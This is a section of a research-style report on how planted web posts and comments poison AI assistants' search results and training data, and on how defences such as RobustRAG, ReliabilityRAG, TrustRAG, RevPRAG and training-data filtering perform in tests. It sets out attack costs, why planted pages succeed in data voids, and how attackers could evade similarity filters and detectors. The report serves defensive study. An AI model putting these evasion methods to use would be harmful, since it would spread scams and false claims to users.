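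Some evidence from commercial models suggests that malicious material spreads widely through training. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) compared the malicious domains in four models' output. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 shared 2,689 domains, about 75% of the total, and 2,029 domains came up in all four models. The paper attributes this overlap to the companies all drawing training data from the public web. Although the scammers were probably trying to reach people rather than training sets, the overlap suggests that text widespread enough to enter one company's training data will often enter its competitors' too. In live search, by contrast, assistants often cite different pages, so a planted post may reach only one of them.

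### Compared with planting text in live search

The clearest disadvantage of planting text in training data is the delay. Doubao repeated a purchased post 88 minutes after the researchers paid for it, while text aimed at training data may have no effect until a new model is released many months later. An attacker who targets live search can also check the assistant's answer the next morning, improve the wording and try again.

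For anything resembling ordinary promotion, planting text in training data also costs far more than planting it in live search. The vendor in the Fudan experiment charged $1.08 per post. At that price, the 6,300 comments in the most optimistic calculation would cost about $6,800, and the 263,000 in the brand calculation about $284,000. Automated comment spam is surely cheaper than posts from established accounts, but the attacker would still be paying for thousands of comments, when one or a few posts on a subject that no other pages cover can achieve the same result in live search.

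Text planted in training data does last longer than text planted for retrieval. An assistant that searches may keep repeating a deleted post for a couple of weeks or more, but a comment in a training snapshot stays there, and developers may reuse the snapshot for their next model. To remove the comment's effect, a developer has to notice it and then train the model further or retrain it from scratch on cleaner data. Permanence can also be a problem for the attacker, because a scammer whose phone number gets disconnected can edit a live page but can't update a model.

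Planted training text could also affect answers that an assistant gives without searching. In the mental-health audit, GPT-5.4 mini gave about half of its answers this way. Training can also influence searches, because ChatGPT often adds brands that its model already favours to its queries. If planted text led a model to favour a brand, that brand's pages might therefore be retrieved more often, but no experiment has yet traced planted text from a training set to a live search.

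## Defences and how they have fared in tests

Developers can limit which sites an assistant reads, make it compare sources, screen pages for planted text, warn users, or clean its training data. Researchers have tested some of these defences in the laboratory and only proposed others. The most effective ones rely on legitimate pages about the subject, which may not exist in a data void.

### Blocking or downgrading sources

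The simplest defence against planted comments is to block the sites where strangers can post them. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this on Co-STORM, the deep-research agent that cited every altered page it received. They blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, and reran their 176 questions. A comment on a blocked site can't reach the agent, so the test measured only how blocking affected the reports.

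Because Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. A language model that graded the reports from 1 to 5 gave them an average of 4.26, down from 4.30. A measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking user-generated pages makes reports worse, but the measured losses are small. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and that neither measure captures what first-hand accounts add. That is plausible for questions like where to eat brunch, but the test doesn't show it. OpenAI's research product already cites almost no user-generated pages, so a company can evidently build a usable product without them.

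Blocking a site may help more on some subjects than on others, so a developer could block Reddit for medical questions and keep it for questions about restaurants. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues took 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances, most of which have little good evidence behind them. When software planted a recommendation in the search results, in 10% of cases Co-STORM's reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

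A blocklist protects only against the sites on it. The vendor in the $14 purchase posted on five Chinese sites, none of which is among the eight on the list. The list also would not have stopped the pages that Guerra and colleagues put on their own domains, or the scam PDFs on hacked government sites.

A gentler approach is to rank doubtful sources lower. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one site contributes to an answer, giving less weight to recent posts on open platforms, and checking for bursts of similar posts. They haven't tested any of these. Checking for bursts might have caught their own vendor, whose 13 posts went up in under half an hour, but a vendor could easily spread the posts over a week.

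Giving new sites less weight and limiting each site's share of the results also hurt honest sites. Suppose an assistant retrieves 1,000 pages from sites less than a year old, and 20 of them contain planted claims. Halving the weight of every new site demotes those 20 pages along with 980 honest ones. A new clinic can't make its website older, while an attacker with some money can buy an old domain or rent an established account. Limiting each site's share can remove useful material, since some narrow questions have only one good specialist source.

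### Letting the sources vote

Another approach is to limit how much any one retrieved page can affect the answer, since some pages may be false. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present a version called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, and software combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt the answer it contributes to, but not the other answers being combined.

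Suppose a search returns ten passages about who designed a bridge, one of them planted, and each passage gets one vote. Of the nine honest passages, six name Ito, one names Park and two name no one. Ito wins however the planted passage is worded, by six votes to two if it names Park and by six to one if it names an invented third designer.

In general, let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the honest passages, and let $k'$ be the number of planted passages. The leading answer is certain to win if

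$$v_1-v_2>k'.$$

In the example, the lead is five and there is one planted passage. If the honest passages had split two to one, the planted passage could have forced a tie, and the guarantee wouldn't apply. The guarantee also limits only the attacker's effect on the vote, so if most honest passages are wrong, the vote reliably produces a wrong answer.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions. For free text, where "Ito" and "the designer was Ito" are the same answer, RobustRAG counts keywords. It keeps a word if at least $\mu$ of the separate answers contain it, where

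$$\mu=\min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

in the default setting for short answers, and $n$ is the number of passages that gave any answer. The model then writes its final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages again.

In the bridge example, eight passages give an answer, so $\mu$ is 1.6 and a word must appear in at least two passages to be kept. An invented designer's name appears in only one, so it is removed. But if the planted passage names Park, both Park and Ito are kept, and the model has to choose between them. The keyword version is therefore somewhat weaker than a plain vote.

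Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Google results, with ten passages per question, one of them planted. With the small model Mistral-7B, they could prove that the answer would stay correct for 71% of multiple-choice questions about the news. When the model had to write the answer itself, they could prove this with the keyword method for 38% of the news questions and 26% of those from Natural Questions. An attack on a question without a proof would not necessarily succeed. RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's attack on the news questions from 80% to 15%.

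When there was no attack, RobustRAG barely affected short answers. It got 71% of them right, compared with 69% for the ordinary system. Longer answers got worse, with the average score for short biographies falling from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, probably because a list of keywords leaves out most of the passages' content. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

### Using similarity, rank and contradiction

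*TrustRAG* (2025) relies on attackers usually writing similar texts when they plant five for one question. It sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters by meaning and removes a cluster if its texts are suspiciously similar. A separate check for overlapping wording is meant to avoid discarding legitimate texts when only one text is planted. The model then compares the remaining texts with what it learned in training.

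An attacker can respond by making the planted texts less alike. This may not weaken the attack much, since three apparently independent pages persuaded Gemini 3 Flash more often than three copies of one page did.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks for contradictions instead. The model answers from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for conflicts. Software then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked pages if groups tie. The first model reads those pages in full and writes the final answer, so long answers lose less detail than with RobustRAG.

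One defence uses a second model to detect contradictions between retrieved pages. It would remove every planted page as long as fewer than half the pages were planted, the model detected contradictions perfectly, and the honest pages were all relevant and agreed with each other. In simulations where the model missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and planted pages, the defence still worked when about three in ten pages were planted.

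The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini answered 100 news questions correctly, using ten search results:

| Method | No attack | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

A difference of three points on 100 questions could easily be chance. On another set of questions, ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG tied at 60.4% when the planted page came first. ReliabilityRAG's advantage was clearer on biographies, where it scored 80.1 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG.

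For longer lists of results, ReliabilityRAG samples pages, favouring those ranked higher. With 50 results, it draws two pages at a time, 20 times over, and each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. On average, the top page appears about four times among the 40 pages drawn. The bottom page has only about a 2% chance of being drawn at all, so a page planted there is usually left out of the sample.

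ReliabilityRAG is weakest when the attacker's page ranks first in the search results. In a test with hidden commands instead of false claims, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time from first place and 1% from last. From first place, it succeeded more often against ReliabilityRAG than against RobustRAG. Shen and colleagues argue that the ranking can be trusted because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, which makes first place hard to win. That is reasonable for a query like "best-selling sedan in the US", but not for an invented term that only the attacker has written about.

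Newer defences refine these methods. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the results from several small samples of the retrieved texts, and *RAGSentinel* (2026) checks for consensus among them. Both have mathematical guarantees. PRA-RAG's default test has one planted text among eight, which is a fairly easy case for any method that relies on the majority.

*GuardRAG* (October 2026) retrieves more texts than usual, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and discards suspicious groups. It needs no extra calls to a language model, and it reduced the success of several attacks across six models. According to the paper, it can fail when the search returns only a few planted texts, because they don't form a recognisable group. It may also discard legitimate texts because they agree closely, which would sometimes remove the best-supported answer.

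### Why voting fails in a data void

Xiang and colleagues state that their problem is solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber planted ones, which is often not the case in a data void. For example, if someone asks about an invented medical technique, the search might return one planted page and nine pages on other subjects. The model then answers "I don't know" from each of the nine and repeats the claim from the planted page.

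When only the planted page answers the question, both defences repeat its claim, as an undefended assistant would. RobustRAG ignores passages that give no answer, so the number of passages it counts, $n$, is 1 and the threshold a keyword must reach, $\mu$, is 0.2. The planted keyword meets that threshold by appearing once. One appearance is enough whenever five or fewer passages give an answer, because 0.2 × 5 is 1. ReliabilityRAG, as tested, also drops irrelevant pages before it looks for contradictions, which leaves the planted page as the only member of the largest consistent group.

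This problem also affects real subjects. Shen and colleagues checked the Google results for their test questions and found that only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. That is two or three documents in a set of ten, which an attacker could match in number by planting two or three. The scarcity of documents with the correct answer probably also explains why RobustRAG's guarantee covers so few free-text answers.

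A stricter filter fails in the opposite way, by removing legitimate documents. *CamoDocs* tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional events, which a model can answer only from the documents it retrieves. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of those documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. The problem also occurs at thresholds other than the filter's default. On subjects new to the model, such a filter would block planted pages mainly because it blocks nearly all pages.

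An assistant could also require two sources before repeating a claim. This would have stopped many of the single pages in the field experiment by Guerra and colleagues, but it would also exclude a council meeting story that only one local paper covered. An attacker could get around the rule by planting a second page, much as Ron Stoner did with his website and Wikipedia edit. Doubao cited nearly seven planted articles per answer about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which would have looked like a strong consensus if the assistant had taken a vote among its sources.

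### Detecting planted text

Some attacks on document collections use strings of odd words that a computer has chosen to match a question. Such text has high perplexity, so a filter can often catch it, but planted comments are ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested three standard detectors on 300 Reddit-style snippets containing planted text and 300 clean ones of the same length. Given a random planted snippet and a random clean one, the detectors correctly identified the planted one 61.5%, 65.0% and 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

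Even those scores overstate how well the usual filter works. It removes high-perplexity text, but the planted text was more fluent than the comments people had written, so the filter would discard the real comments first. Removing low-perplexity text instead would penalise people who write clearly.

A language model could read each snippet and judge whether it looks like manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many more model calls this would take but didn't test its accuracy. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% more calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They also considered training a small, cheap classifier, but it would need labelled examples of planted comments, which they say don't exist, and it would always lag behind new styles of attack. It might also remove honest comments that recommend a product.

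Checking the finished report didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues found that successfully attacked reports were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on different questions about the same subject were to each other. On Co-STORM, the similarity was 0.857 for the attacked reports and 0.723 for the clean pairs. This is a weak test, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. A fairer test would use a second clean run of the same question as the baseline. Even then, the check would be hard to use in practice, because a working assistant has no clean report to compare against and one added sentence hardly changes a 500-word report.

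Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of the text. They record these activations as the model prepares to answer and train a detector on two kinds of case: those where the model read accurate text and answered correctly, and those where it read planted text and gave the attacker's answer. The detector compares each new answer with labelled examples and assigns it to the closest kind.

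In tests with five planted texts per question, RevPRAG caught about 98% of the planted answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the correct ones. Even at that error rate, most of its warnings would be false if attacks were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were planted, the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 planted answers in every 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right.

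The test used older models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The method needs access to the model's internals, so for a closed model, only the company running it could use the method. The two kinds of training case leave out honest mistakes and questions with no accurate text to retrieve, so high accuracy on well-known facts is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a data void.

Attackers can also practise against a detector. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that this makes filters fragile, and cites an attack that uses a model trained to write planted texts that survive rewording and reranking. RevPRAG's developers can retrain it on new attacks, but only once they have examples.

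### Warning the user

Warning users about a page does less harm to an honest site than blocking it, because the page stays in the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that assistants flag citations that are unusually recent, come mostly from a few sites, or come from sites where anyone can post. They haven't tested whether users would notice the flags or believe the claims less. Assistants already add some warnings themselves. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, they did so in about 27% of the answers that cited or used a planted page, but the experiment didn't test the warnings on human readers.

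A useful test would show people the same answers with and without the label, and would include both true and false claims, because a label that makes people doubt everything equally doesn't help them. It should also run long enough for the novelty to wear off. More than a tenth of Gemini's citations on American politics went to sources that are easy to post to, so its users would see the label often, usually beside something harmless.

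Telling people to check for themselves may not help, since searching online sometimes made false news more convincing in experiments by Aslett and colleagues. If few reliable pages cover the topic, the search might return the planted page again. A label such as "we found only one source for this" at least gives users information they couldn't easily get from the answer itself.

### Protecting training data

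Some image datasets now include hashes, which stop attacks where someone buys an expired domain and replaces the picture. They don't protect against text that was already false when the crawler copied it, and a harmless change such as resizing a picture also breaks the match.

Wikipedia's snapshots have a different weakness, which is that attackers can predict when each article will be copied. Copying the articles in random order would make a short-lived edit much less likely to be included. For example, if the copying took 24 hours, an edit that lasted one hour would have about a 4% chance of being included. Delaying the snapshot's release by a few days and applying any corrections editors made in the meantime would remove more of the false text. But neither change helps against an edit that nobody notices, such as Stoner's.

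For comments, Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers prepare web pages for training:

- remove comments, or filter them separately from the main text
- give less weight to pages where people can post without an account
- compare copies of a page from different dates and flag new comments

The researchers did not test any of these defences. Removing comments looks the most promising, because a planted comment can currently get into the training data if the article it appears under is good. If the removal software missed one comment in 20, an attacker who wanted 250 planted documents in the training data would have to try about 3.8 million pages instead of 190,000. The developer would also lose honest comments, and would have to decide what to do with forums, which consist almost entirely of comments. Flagging new comments is less precise, since honest comments are also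 new when posted.

Defences may be easier to add in website software. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85.2% of the pages with comments. If WordPress required an account to comment by default, that one change could make automated posting harder on much of the web, though existing sites might keep their old settings.

Quality filters and rewriting by a language model are the two defences with measured results, and developers adopted both for reasons other than defence. Rewriting worked less well against marketers, since most of the planted brand claims remained in the rewritten text.

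### Would attackers be deterred?

Most defences make an attack either less likely to work or more expensive. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, uses game theory to compare these two approaches. The model is purely theoretical and covers attempts to manipulate how a language model ranks products.

Two companies sell the same thing and share a market worth 1 in each period. Each can behave honestly or attack. An attack costs $c$ and works with probability $p$. If only one company's attack works, that company takes the whole market. If both attacks work, the answers get worse and some users leave, so the market shrinks to a fraction $\beta$ of its value. After the first attack, both companies attack forever.

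An attack against an honest rival gains $p/2-c$ in the first period, because the attacker already had half the market. What holds the company back is the damage from all the later rounds. How much that matters depends on $\delta$, the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. Both companies stay honest if $\delta$ is at least

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}.$$

A lower $\delta^*$ is better, because even fairly impatient companies will then stay honest. With $\beta=0.4$, the formula gives these values:

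| Chance that an attack works | $\delta^*$ if an attack costs 0.05 | $\delta^*$ if an attack costs 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.45 | An attack never pays |

Raising the cost of attacks helps in every row. When attacks are cheap, lowering their success rate from 90% to 50% makes honesty slightly harder to sustain. At 90%, the companies have a reason not to start a fight because it would ruin the market for both, and this deterrent weakens at 50% because a fight would do less damage. Honesty becomes easier to sustain only with a much larger reduction, to 20%.

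Hu also finds "futile defense regions", where limiting the success rate changes nothing. Suppose attackers can choose how much effort to make, and an attack with success rate $p$ costs $0.1p^2$. With $\beta=0.4$ and $\delta=0.6$, the most profitable attack works about 36% of the time, so capping the success rate at 50% has no effect. A 10% cap would still leave a weak attack profitable, since weak attacks cost almost nothing.

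Attacks would have to become much more expensive for cost to deter attackers. An attack that works 30% of the time in a market worth $10,000 per period loses money in the first period only if it costs more than $1,500, roughly a hundred times the price of the Fudan purchase. Requiring an account or a delay of a few days would add far less than that, although it might discourage someone promoting a small restaurant.

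The surprising results depend on two rivals who can see each other's attacks and fear retaliation. Software companies competing for recommendations may fit that description, but a scammer who plants a fake airline phone number doesn't. Scammers have no share of an honest market to lose, so lowering the success rate always reduces their expected profit, though perhaps not enough to deter them. Cutting the success rate of a $14 attack from one in three to one in six doubles the cost per success to $84, which is still far less than the $2,500 that one developer lost to a fake Solana website.
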